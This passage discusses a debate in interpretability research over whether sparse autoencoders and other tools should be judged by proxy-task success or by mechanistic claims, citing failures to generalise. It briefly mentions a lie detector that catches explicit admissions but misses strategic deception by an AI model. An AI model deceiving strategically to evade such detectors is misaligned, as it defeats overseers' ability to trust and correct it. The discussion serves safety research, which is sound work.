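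The argument also draws on the team's experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and in hindsight thinks this taught it little. It learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, its prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false.

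Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite the failure of SAE classifiers on unfamiliar data as evidence that such explanations are a real problem, and also mention edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a similar case, in which a refusal feature found using conversations failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

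Both sides cite much the same finding about SAE classifiers, Joshi and colleagues to show why success on one dataset isn't enough, and Nanda and colleagues to show that a well-chosen task can expose a weak method. Their positions overlap, since Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, but miss strategic deception. They also accept a falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis as a proxy task, so testing a dependence claim can count as pragmatic work.

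The pragmatic position seems right when researchers can test a tool in the conditions where people will use it, as they can with a monitor that flags bad transcripts. The objection from Joshi and colleagues matters more when nobody can run that test, as with a model's behaviour in a situation it has never faced. Researchers then need some reason to expect that success on today's tasks will carry over, and a claim about the mechanism could provide one. This idea is still mostly untested. Joshi and colleagues argue that their framework can indicate which changes in the data will make a method fail, but they leave testing such predictions in advance to future work.
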